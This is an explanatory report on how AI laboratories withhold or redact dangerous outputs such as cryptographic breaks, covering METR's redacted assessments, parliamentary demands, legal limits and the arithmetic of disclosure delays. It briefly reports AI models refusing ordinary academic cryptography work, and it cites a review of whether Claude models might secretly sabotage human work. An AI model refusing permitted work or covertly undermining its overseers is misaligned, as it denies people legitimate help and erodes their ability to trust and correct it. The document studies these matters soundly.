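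Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears for public research. He writes that AI models have begun refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic work that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. He also describes a new Anthropic rule that forbids customers, even security specialists the company has vetted, from using Claude to develop better ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards might block some permitted work, including the design of new cryptography, but expected them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models.

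That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because few people do research in cryptography. If one session in 20,000 involved such research, the safeguards could block all of those sessions and still affect only 0.005% of the total. A more useful figure would be the share of legitimate cryptographers' requests that the safeguards refuse.

Even if research continues, withholding the methods prevents outside cryptographers from checking whether other algorithms share the weaknesses. They have to accept the companies' assurance that the post-quantum standards do not. As a compromise, the companies could show the methods to a few independent experts, who could then publish an assessment of which algorithms are at risk and roughly how much an attack would cost. This would resemble the review of the lattice papers but would need tighter security. Drake blamed leaks from that review partly on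 the number of people involved and their use of Slack, an ordinary office messaging service.

### Rumours and partial warnings

The leaks added to rumours that had been spreading for days. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and predicted that some of the new algorithms would break cryptography in current use. Mowshowitz thinks much of the early alarm came from people misinterpreting this post. By 28 November, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was responding to rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, which could have broken RSA. Coinbase had seen no specific information about an immediate threat.

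The review group was supposed to calm such fears, but its website appeared that weekend with a list of eminent cryptographers and a statement marked "Forthcoming". In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) points out the irony that people took the existence of a careful process as evidence of catastrophe. The group could have avoided some of this alarm by launching before it had a case to review, or by waiting until its statement was ready.

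The title of Anthropic's main paper also leaked. Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on the paper, posted a hash of its title on 29 November, and by the next morning someone had worked out the title. A title is short enough that people can hash guesses until one matches. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long string of secret random characters to the title before hashing it.

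The lattice papers and the government's warnings then arrived so close together that they were easy to confuse. On 3 December, Knodel treated the review group's finding about the lattice papers as the main answer to the rumours and concluded that "we are largely fine". Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had also found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, introduced the NSA's warning as one about quantum computers, although discoveries by AI companies had prompted it. Both writers know the subject well, so other readers had little chance of telling the two stories apart. In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies distinguished the two in a few sentences without revealing a method. They may not have been ready to issue it sooner, since VandeHei reports that the NSA published its warning earlier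 than they expected.

The warnings were more useful to organisations with the expertise to act on them. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography. People without that expertise had less to guide them, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply.

Google and Mozilla's announcement also gave attackers a better idea of where to look, though not the method. Two people had told the Financial Times that the discoveries did not compromise RSA-2048, the most familiar alternative to elliptic-curve cryptography. Anyone who combined that report with the announcement could guess that the weaknesses concerned elliptic curves, and on 7 December the New York Times named elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern. The companies could not have kept the affected algorithms secret for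 long, because defenders have to know which ones to stop using.

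## Who has the authority to decide

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government before withholding their cryptographic methods, and outsiders still do not know who had final authority. Usually no law determines in advance who decides, so whoever holds the output does. Others can influence the decision only if they know the output exists.

| Decider | Knowledge | Independence | Power to enforce | Accountability |
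|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Has the output, the records behind it and the staff who understand it | Low, because it gains or loses from publication | Complete over its own unreleased outputs, none over anyone else's | To its owners, and to regulators where a law applies |
| Outside evaluator or panel | Sees what the laboratory chooses to show | Depends on who pays and who controls access | Usually only the power to disagree in public | To its funders and its reputation |
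| Journal or conference | Sees the manuscript and can call on specialists | Fairly high, though editors want important papers | Can reject a paper but cannot stop the authors from posting it | To its members and readers |
| Government | May know what attackers are doing, but may not know the output exists | Independent of the company, with its own interest in secrets | Can fine, prosecute and sometimes obtain a court order | To courts and voters, who may not see the evidence |

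### The laboratory's conflict of interest

A laboratory may keep a document secret because attackers or competitors could use it, or because it would embarrass the laboratory. Outsiders cannot easily tell which without reading the document. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. These motives can overlap, since both could apply to a single training method.

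Suppose a company withholds 100 documents and cites the risk of misuse every time, but the reason is genuine for only 60. Its explanation doesn't help an outsider work out which 60. Suppose an independent reviewer then sees all the documents and endorses 95% of the justified decisions and 20% of the others. The reviewer endorses 65 decisions, of which 57, or 88%, are justified. If the reviewer depends on the company's goodwill and endorses half of the unjustified decisions, the share falls to 74%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an outside check is less useful when the reviewer depends on the company.

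Concern for reputation is the hardest motive to detect. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former staff, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on some "strategic" work. The newspaper also reported that the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it feared seeming to retaliate against a rival. A person close to DeepMind replied that the company did not block papers on security flaws and routinely published them under a responsible disclosure policy.

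Outsiders know about that vetting mainly because staff talked to a journalist. The rules that laboratories publish cover narrower subjects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have public policies on flaws in other people's software, with deadlines or conditions that a maintainer can hold the companies to. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains only a general expectation that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. A biologist or mathematician could not learn from any of these documents how the company would decide about a particular design or proof.

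### METR and the missing evidence

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. People wrote the assessment, but a reader would face the same problem with a redacted document written by an AI system.

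Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists some of what was missing: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

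A reader therefore knows that evidence is missing, roughly what it concerns, that it mattered, and why Anthropic removed it, which is much better than an unmarked gap. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator might have drawn a different conclusion from the same material, so the reader has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

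The remaining evidence leaves a lot of room for this judgement. METR's main public calculation, based on benchmark scores, put the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence is stronger than the public evidence, but readers cannot check whether it is.

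An earlier Anthropic document shows why it helps to have someone compare the public and private versions. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but left out how close that estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use that July were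 low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How independent is the evaluator?

Two months before METR published its assessment, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR could not restrain Anthropic because it had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thought that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

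The assessment contains some evidence for each side. METR publicly criticised the redactions and the August report, which a captive evaluator would probably not have done. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. But Anthropic dropped a planned check, of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising redactions. Gyges's point about authority therefore holds even if METR's staff behave impeccably.

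The terms of access also affect what readers can infer when a report mentions no redactions. METR had run a pilot project with four companies earlier in the year, and any of them could withdraw partway through. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the evaluators mentioned redactions only when they considered them highly relevant to their conclusions about risk. Companies had removed other supporting details without any note in the text, so readers who find no mention of a redaction cannot conclude that there was none.

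Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raised a broader objection in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that auditors need settled standards, and that research on losing control of AI has not produced them. Accountants can check confidential books because they largely agree on what the entries mean. Researchers still disagree about what counts as evidence that a model is safe, and they can't settle the question if only a few of them see the evidence.

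### A parliament asks for the full report

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November asking for either the complete METR safety report or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, described the missing information as "highly commercially sensitive" and repeated that it could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. Her letter gave a general reason for the redactions but did not explain each one.

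Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that reasons for withholding information from the public did not justify withholding it from a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

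Byrne is right that the two decisions are separate. A company can fear that a committee will leak material, but it has to weigh that risk directly, and Anthropic had already let METR see the material. The stated reason is also ambiguous. Helping rivals speed up would harm the public if faster AI progress is dangerous, but it would also take away Anthropic's lead. Readers can't tell from the letter which motive the company had. Commons committees can formally demand documents, but they have few practical ways to punish a refusal. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress, which can enforce its demands through the courts, should subpoena the company.

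### Journals and conferences

AI researchers have tried giving this authority to their conferences. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 answered at least part of the survey, and 59% of those supported review before publication for work with "some chance of adverse impact".

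Most respondents also favoured openness, but more for some parts of a project than for others. While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought the same of the trained model. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations most, rating them above 2. Respondents working in the United States gave the US military 0.73. This suggests many would have preferred a scientific body to a government as the reviewer, although the low response rate means the survey may not represent the field. The respondents were also thinking about papers by people, years before AI systems could produce research of their own.

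NeurIPS tried ethics review the following year. Authors had to discuss the broader impact of their work, and technical reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns. According to the organisers, 13 of more than 9,000 submissions went to specialist ethics reviewers. The conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition of changes such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing risks more clearly. Reviewers considered ethics in general, including privacy and consent, so the four rejections do not show how many papers were dangerous to publish.

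The conference later made this process routine. Its 2025 checklist asked authors about possible harm to society and about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. Ethics reviewers examined flagged papers, and the organisers could reject a paper in extreme cases. Security conferences have more specific requirements. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, for example, expects authors who have found a flaw to tell those affected, normally 45 to 90 days before publication, and can reject a paper that raises serious ethical concerns.

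Preprint servers review papers earlier but less thoroughly. The biology server bioRxiv, for example, screens submissions for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk.

Conferences have little control over whether information gets out, because many authors post their papers online before the reviewers decide. Rejection denies them recognition but leaves the paper online. Companies may not need a conference. Anthropic, for example, released its lattice papers itself. Journal editors have more influence when authors badly want their approval. *Science* had this influence when it accepted tiered access to the data on redesigned proteins.

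### When a government can stop publication

US courts strongly disfavour government bans on publication, which lawyers call prior restraints. In 1971, in *New York Times v. United States*, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government can punish some publications afterwards, but it has to meet a much heavier burden to prevent one. In 1931, the Court gave the sailing dates of troopships in wartime as an example of information the government could ban from publication. The 1979 injunction against *The Progressive* is a rare case in which the government met that burden.

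Courts have not settled whether text from an AI system counts as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. But a laboratory that chooses, explains and publishes an output is acting much like any other publisher, so courts would probably apply the presumption to a ban. An official who wanted to stop the release of an exploit would then have to show that serious harm would follow directly and almost immediately, which would be easier for an unrepaired flaw in a power grid than for an early mathematical idea. Officials could still ask a company to stay silent, as the NSA reportedly did over cryptographic research. The presumption also does not help outsiders obtain an output that a company prefers not to release.

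The government has more control over people it has entrusted with secrets. Many former intelligence and military employees must submit their writing for official review before publishing it. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five of them argued that the rules were vague and gave officials too much discretion. A federal appeals court upheld the system, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals court relied on a 1980 decision that let the government take a former CIA officer's book earnings because he had skipped the review, even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information.

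This duty comes from the agreements that employees sign, so it doesn't apply to an AI output merely because it is dangerous. It could become relevant if laboratory staff obtained security clearances, an option the NSA was reportedly considering for sensitive cryptographic work. Those employees might then need permission to write about related outputs, even after leaving the company.

Export controls apply more broadly. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a company may need a licence to send controlled technology abroad or to show it to a foreign national inside the country. But the regulations generally do not cover unclassified information that the company makes freely available to everyone, with exceptions such as some encryption software. If a model designed an improved part for chip-making equipment, the laboratory might need a licence to send the design to one engineer in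 another country, but not to post it on its website. Export rules can therefore make managed access legally harder than full publication, and they were one of the obstacles to sharing the H5N1 details with selected scientists.

Courts have not settled how far such licensing can go. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, challenged the licence requirement for publishing his encryption program. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled, two to one, that the requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place.

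The Atomic Energy Act, which the government used against *The Progressive*, comes closest to an automatic ban. Its category of "restricted data" covers information on weapon designs, on producing material such as plutonium, and on using that material to produce energy. Such data is "born secret", meaning restricted from the moment it exists, so a bomb design could become restricted as soon as a model wrote it, even if the model had used only public sources. Anyone who passed it on with reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help a foreign country could go to prison, and the government could ask a court to prevent publication. It is uncertain whether courts would uphold such a ban on a private company's output. The United States has no equivalent law for virus designs or software exploits.

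### Redaction rules in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers what AI companies may remove from documents it requires them to publish. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and developers of the most powerful models must publish a report when they release one. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the full text for five years. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer.

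The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and model reports, without redactions unless national security laws require them. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

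California thus requires a better public explanation of each redaction, while the European code gives a regulator, the AI Office, routine access to the unredacted text. SB 53 does not ensure that anyone outside the company compares the redacted and unredacted versions. The AI Office can compare them, but the public may never learn what it thought of the cuts. Both sets of rules cover a company's safety documents, not the proofs, exploits or designs that its models produce. The California rule also does not cover METR's assessment, because an independent evaluator published it, not a developer complying with the law.

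### How an outsider could check a redaction

US courts have a useful procedure for disputes over withheld government records. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), an agency that withholds requested documents has generally had to list what it withheld and justify each item. A judge can also read the documents in private. Byrne's request for an explanation of every redaction resembles the list, and his request for a confidential copy resembles the private reading.

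METR did something similar for Anthropic in 2025. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators compared the full and redacted versions of a report on whether Claude models might secretly undermine human work. Anthropic had asked them to comment publicly on four questions:

- What kind of information had Anthropic removed, and how much?
- Did METR agree with the reasons given?
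- Had Anthropic struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's?
- Did any removed passage matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

METR confirmed that the public version marked every redaction where it occurred. It found the redactions reasonable on balance, and agreed that they protected against misuse or kept commercially sensitive information from rivals. The comparison also improved the public document, because METR recommended summarising some removed evidence about the differences between models and Anthropic added a summary. But these redactions were small, unlike those in 2026, and Anthropic had chosen the reviewer.

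The answers to such questions need not reveal much. If a reader answers four yes-or-no questions about each of 40 redactions, the answers contain at most 160 bits of information, far too few to convey a long technical method. A single answer can still be sensitive, for example if it confirms that an attack works, so the reader may occasionally have to withhold one.

An evaluator could also publish two conclusions, one based only on the public evidence and one based on all the evidence. The closer the two were, the less a reader would have to take the redacted evidence on trust. METR's public benchmark figure of 1.9 looks close to its overall judgement of about two, but other methods gave such a wide range of results that the public evidence alone supports the conclusion only weakly.

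If a company publishes a hash of the text it removes, others can detect any later change to that text. If it published a separate hash for each of 40 passages, with random characters added before hashing to prevent guessing, a committee could check the 17th passage without seeing the other 39. This would complement California's requirement to keep the full text for five years, though it would prove only that the passage was authentic, not that the company was right to remove it.

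When the material is too long or sensitive for anyone to read in full, a checker could choose passages at random. If eight of 40 redactions are unjustified, a checker who reads ten has about a 92% chance of finding at least one of them. The company must not choose the sample or know it in advance, and the checker must be able to recognise a bad redaction.

For any of these methods, someone other than the company should appoint and pay the checker, and the company should not be able to end the check because it dislikes the findings. The checker should be free to publish a disagreement without revealing the disputed text. Each redaction should have a review date based on the reason for it. Information that would help a competitor may be out of date within a year, while the design of a dangerous virus may need protection for decades. A company that cites competition but wants to keep a passage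 secret for ten years should have to explain why.

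## What review before publication cannot do

An independent checker can tell whether a laboratory had a good reason to withhold an output, but not whether withholding it will prevent harm. The case for review as a safeguard depends on five premises:

1. Reviewers can recognise dangerous material.
2. Withholding the material keeps it from other people.
3. The act of withholding reveals little.
4. Reviewers can correct a wrong decision later.
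5. Review can keep pace with production.

If all five were true, review would stop most misuse of AI outputs. But each is false in some cases, and a laboratory then has to rely on something other than secrecy.

### Whether experts see the same dangers

In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess four real projects from iGEM, an annual genetic engineering competition. One project used insects to spread a protective virus among crops, and another engineered bacteria to make the hallucinogen psilocybin. Participants read four to eight pages about a project, answered questions adapted from US government guidance and rated its risk from 1 to 5. They then decided which of eight precautions to recommend, such as planning how to communicate the results or stopping the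 project. Between 8 and 11 of the experienced reviewers assessed each project.

On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The researchers found no evidence that experts agreed with each other more than students did. Two experts chosen at random agreed on about 60% of the precautions, barely more than the 58% expected if each had picked at random at the experts' average rate of 2.4 precautions out of eight. The experts' estimates of how much current synthetic biology research could be of concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

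US policy required review panels of at least five people. Two of the eight experts who assessed the insect project wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts would agree with them, a random panel of five has a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of including none who would. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance is 51%. Two institutions could therefore reach opposite decisions because their panels had different members. Discussion may not help, because groups that start out in agreement tend to become more certain.

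Experts probably disagree less in ordinary reviews than they did in this study, because Greene and colleagues chose borderline projects, and the experts worked alone and could not question the researchers. The study also measured whether the experts agreed, not whether they were right, since nobody knows the true risk of the projects. But if one expert rates a project 1 and another rates it 4, at least one of them is wrong.

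Experts have similar trouble with AI outputs. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three specialists rated the safety of chatbot replies about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the replies, and the specialists disagreed most about the highest-stakes items.

Reviewers tend to agree more when the questions are narrower. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts judged papers on whether microbes cause cancer. The experts all gave different answers on 7.7% of multiple-choice items, compared with 19.8% of items that asked for a rating. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security measures from 0 to 3 against a fixed guide. They gave the same score 60% of the time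 and were within one point of each other 97% of the time.

A laboratory could ask reviewers whether a procedure includes quantities, or whether a program runs, before asking how dangerous the output is. The *Dual-Use Quickscan*, a web-based tool for life scientists, uses yes-or-no questions in this way to prompt discussion. The answers will not settle whether to publish, but reviewers can use them to tell whether they disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

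Reviewers should also record their judgements separately before they talk. In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers independently rated studies of pandemic policies, then agreed on a rating together. In 21 of 27 cases, the agreed rating matched the harshest individual rating. The paper takes this as a sign that discussion finds problems that individuals miss, but groups deferring to their strictest member would produce the same result. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) points out that wide disagreement can mean that only some of the experts noticed a hazard. Averaging the scores would lose that information, so it is better for the chair to ask the dissenter what they saw.

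Even a good panel will approve some dangerous outputs. Controls on materials can still help, because a DNA supplier that screens orders may stop a dangerous purchase even if reviewers missed the danger in the document the buyer is following.

### What a head start is worth

Withholding an output protects people only until someone steals it, leaks it or discovers the same thing independently. How much the delay helps depends on what defenders can do in the meantime.

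Suppose an AI system has broken an algorithm that 24,000 machines use, and engineers replace 1,000 of the machines a month, so replacement takes two years. If the laboratory publishes the method immediately, each machine is open to attack for 12 months on average, for a total exposure of 288,000 machine-months. If the laboratory withholds the method and someone rediscovers it after three months, the remaining 21,000 machines are exposed for 10.5 months on average, for a total of 220,500 machine-months. Three months of secrecy therefore reduces the total exposure by only 23%.

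When engineers work at a steady pace and the lead is no longer than the repair, the general formula is:

**Share of exposure avoided = 1 − (1 − lead time ÷ repair time)²**

| Time needed for the repair | Avoided with a 3-month lead | Avoided with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 75% | 100% |
| 24 months | 23% | 75% |

The same three months that fully protect users of an ordinary program do little for users of a cryptographic algorithm.

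The formula assumes that secrecy does not slow the repair. If publication alarmed companies into finishing in 18 months instead of 24, the exposure would be 216,000 machine-months, slightly less than with three months of secrecy. Laboratories that withhold a method therefore need to know how quickly defenders will finish the repair without seeing it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

One way to estimate the lead is to ask when anyone will be able to download a model as capable as the one that made the discovery. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each leading open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves, with the first publicly available closed model that matched or beat its benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's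 Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its developers released the weights on 4 November, and the gap had grown by a day every day since.

The gap between open-weight models and the frontier is wider in some subjects. In October, *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, compared with an average of four months for general ability since the start of the year. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested cybersecurity skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

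In the example of the two-year repair, a lead of 93 days would avoid about a quarter of the exposure, and a lead of six and a half months would avoid nearly half. But a gap between models is only a rough guide to how long a single result will stay secret.

Raschka compared publicly available models, but Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses. If such a model is three months from release, followers may need three months longer than his figures suggest. Benchmarks can also understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

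Luck can also shorten the lead, since a weaker model that makes a thousand attempts may find something that a stronger model found in ten. Competitors with their own closed models may not be behind at all, and two laboratories separately found cryptographic weaknesses in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI noted in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs."

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that it was no longer possible to limit powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Shortly before, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks. But CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out, was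 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A lead of a few months is long enough to repair many software flaws, so Uren's conclusion is too strong for those, though it is more convincing for weaknesses that take years to repair.

Since laboratories cannot control how fast others catch up, they can usually gain more by shortening the repair. In the example, if the repair took 12 months instead of 24, a three-month lead would avoid 44% of the exposure instead of 23%, and immediate publication would lead to half as much exposure.

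### What withholding gives away

News that a result exists can help someone else find it. Suppose exactly one of 20 algorithms is weak, and a rival team would need three months to examine each. Working in random order, the team would take about 32 months on average to find the weak one, and it may never start because it expects to find nothing. If a rumour narrows the search to four algorithms, the average falls to seven and a half months. The team also knows there is something to find, so it is less likely to give up after a failure.

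The US government's warning about cryptography on 2 December 2026 shows how quickly an expert can narrow a search. That same day, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda analyzed what the warning implied in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He thought that RSA and a larger curve might still serve as a stopgap.

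The NSA's main message recommended post-quantum cryptography in general and left the agency's own stricter rules, which require the largest versions of the new standards, to a footnote. Valsorda also inferred from this omission that there was no new concern about the standards themselves. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI three days later confirmed this.

Staff and reviewers also give clues. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings. By 5 December, Cook (2026) was already considering in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* how strong 256-bit elliptic curves would be if the rumours were true. Mowshowitz points out that some rumours were wrong. False leads waste attackers' time, but they also waste defenders' time, and Caputo,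 Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

A warning can still do more good than harm. In the example of the 24,000 machines, suppose the laboratory issues a warning without the method, companies respond by finishing in 18 months, and the clue in the warning cuts the lead from three months to one. The exposure is then about 193,000 machine-months, compared with 220,500 if the laboratory had said nothing. But if companies ignore the warning and still take 24 months, the exposure rises to 264,500. A warning works best when people can learn from it exactly what to replace and are able to replace it.

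Visible redactions also give readers clues about which details matter. If a bakery publishes a bread recipe but blacks out the temperature at which the dough rises, a competitor knows to test different temperatures and may need only ten loaves to find the right one. In a long technical document, a redaction may save the reader the hardest part of the work, which is deciding which of 40 steps needs attention.

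Hiding the fact that something was withheld conflicts with the need for accountability. METR's readers, for example, benefited from knowing that Anthropic had removed evidence and roughly what it concerned. A laboratory can reduce the conflict by giving an independent checker a copy with the cuts marked and publishing only a general description of them. It can also delay every result in a category by the same period. If it holds all its cryptography papers for 90 days, outsiders learn nothing from the delay of any one paper.

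Even a repair can reveal the flaw it fixes. The Firefox browser's developers publish its code, so a security fix can become public before users receive it in an update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases at a cost of about $1,000 each. Hiding the written description of a flaw does little good when the fix is already public. Software developers can help more by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and by installing updates automatically.

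### Two kinds of mistake

Wrongly withholding work may cause harm that nobody notices, so nobody asks the laboratory to reconsider. This can make withholding less safe than it seems, even though the laboratory can reverse the decision later.

Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in a radio chip used in insulin pumps. The laboratory tells the one pump manufacturer it knows about and withholds the report. Two other manufacturers use the same chip but never hear of the flaw, so they leave it in place. They can't complain about the decision to withhold the report because they don't know about it. If the laboratory had published the report and an attacker had used it, investigators would probably have traced the attack to the publication, and the reviewers would have had to defend themselves.

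Reviewers therefore get more feedback when they wrongly release something than when they wrongly withhold it, so a reviewer who wants to avoid blame will tend to withhold too much. This pressure does not operate everywhere. Greene and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that institutional panels approve nearly all the biology projects they see.

Outsiders have seldom been able to study either mistake. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that international and medical organisations called for reviews that weigh the harms and benefits of research, and that three major British research funders adopted such procedures in 2005. But there was little public explanation of how anyone carried out the assessments.

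When a laboratory withholds something, it can make unseen harm easier to notice by writing down who could have used the information and how the delay might harm them. In the pump example, asking who else uses the chip would have led the laboratory to the other two manufacturers. It could then have told them privately, which is often a better correction than late publication.

A decision to publish can also become wrong later. Suppose a laboratory finds that no public model can supply two difficult steps of a procedure, and publishes the procedure without them. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the performance of the best models within a year or less. Within a couple of years, someone might be able to fill in both steps using a model on their home computer, where no company monitors the request.

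Laboratories have unreleased models similar to those the public will have later, so a reviewer could ask the strongest one to complete a redacted document before publication. If it succeeds, the redaction will probably protect the secret only until public models catch up, and the laboratory has to decide whether that leaves enough time for a repair. Looking too far ahead would be a mistake, because some future model could complete almost any redacted document, and a laboratory that withheld them all would publish almost nothing.

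New facts can have the same effect as new models. If a reviewer approves an output that would be dangerous when combined with one missing fact, they can record that fact on a confidential list. Later reviewers can check other outputs for it, but the list would be valuable to a thief.

When a laboratory discovers that it has published something dangerous, it can still warn people who can fix the flaw or stop the sale of materials. If it also runs a model service, it can watch for users who ask for help with the missing steps.

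### Keeping up with production

AI systems can produce documents faster than specialists can read them, and Anthropic already has thousands of suspected software flaws waiting for review. A laboratory in this position can hire more reviewers, read only a sample or use another AI system to decide what people should read.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory generates 50,000 outputs a month, of which 20 are dangerous. A specialist takes half an hour to read one and recognises three-quarters of the dangerous ones. An AI reviewer flags 90% of the dangerous outputs and 1% of the others.

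| Method | Specialists' time each month | Dangerous outputs stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists read everything | 25,000 hours | 15 |
| Specialists read a random 1,000 | 500 hours | 0.3 |
| AI reads everything and specialists read what it flags | about 260 hours | 13.5 |

Reading every output would take more than 150 full-time specialists. Sampling takes far less work but is almost useless for stopping rare dangers. If the specialists find nothing dangerous in a sample of 1,000 outputs, the laboratory can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of outputs are dangerous. That would still allow for 150 dangerous outputs a month, even if the specialists never made a mistake. Sampling is better for finding common faults, such as a habit of including passwords in reports.

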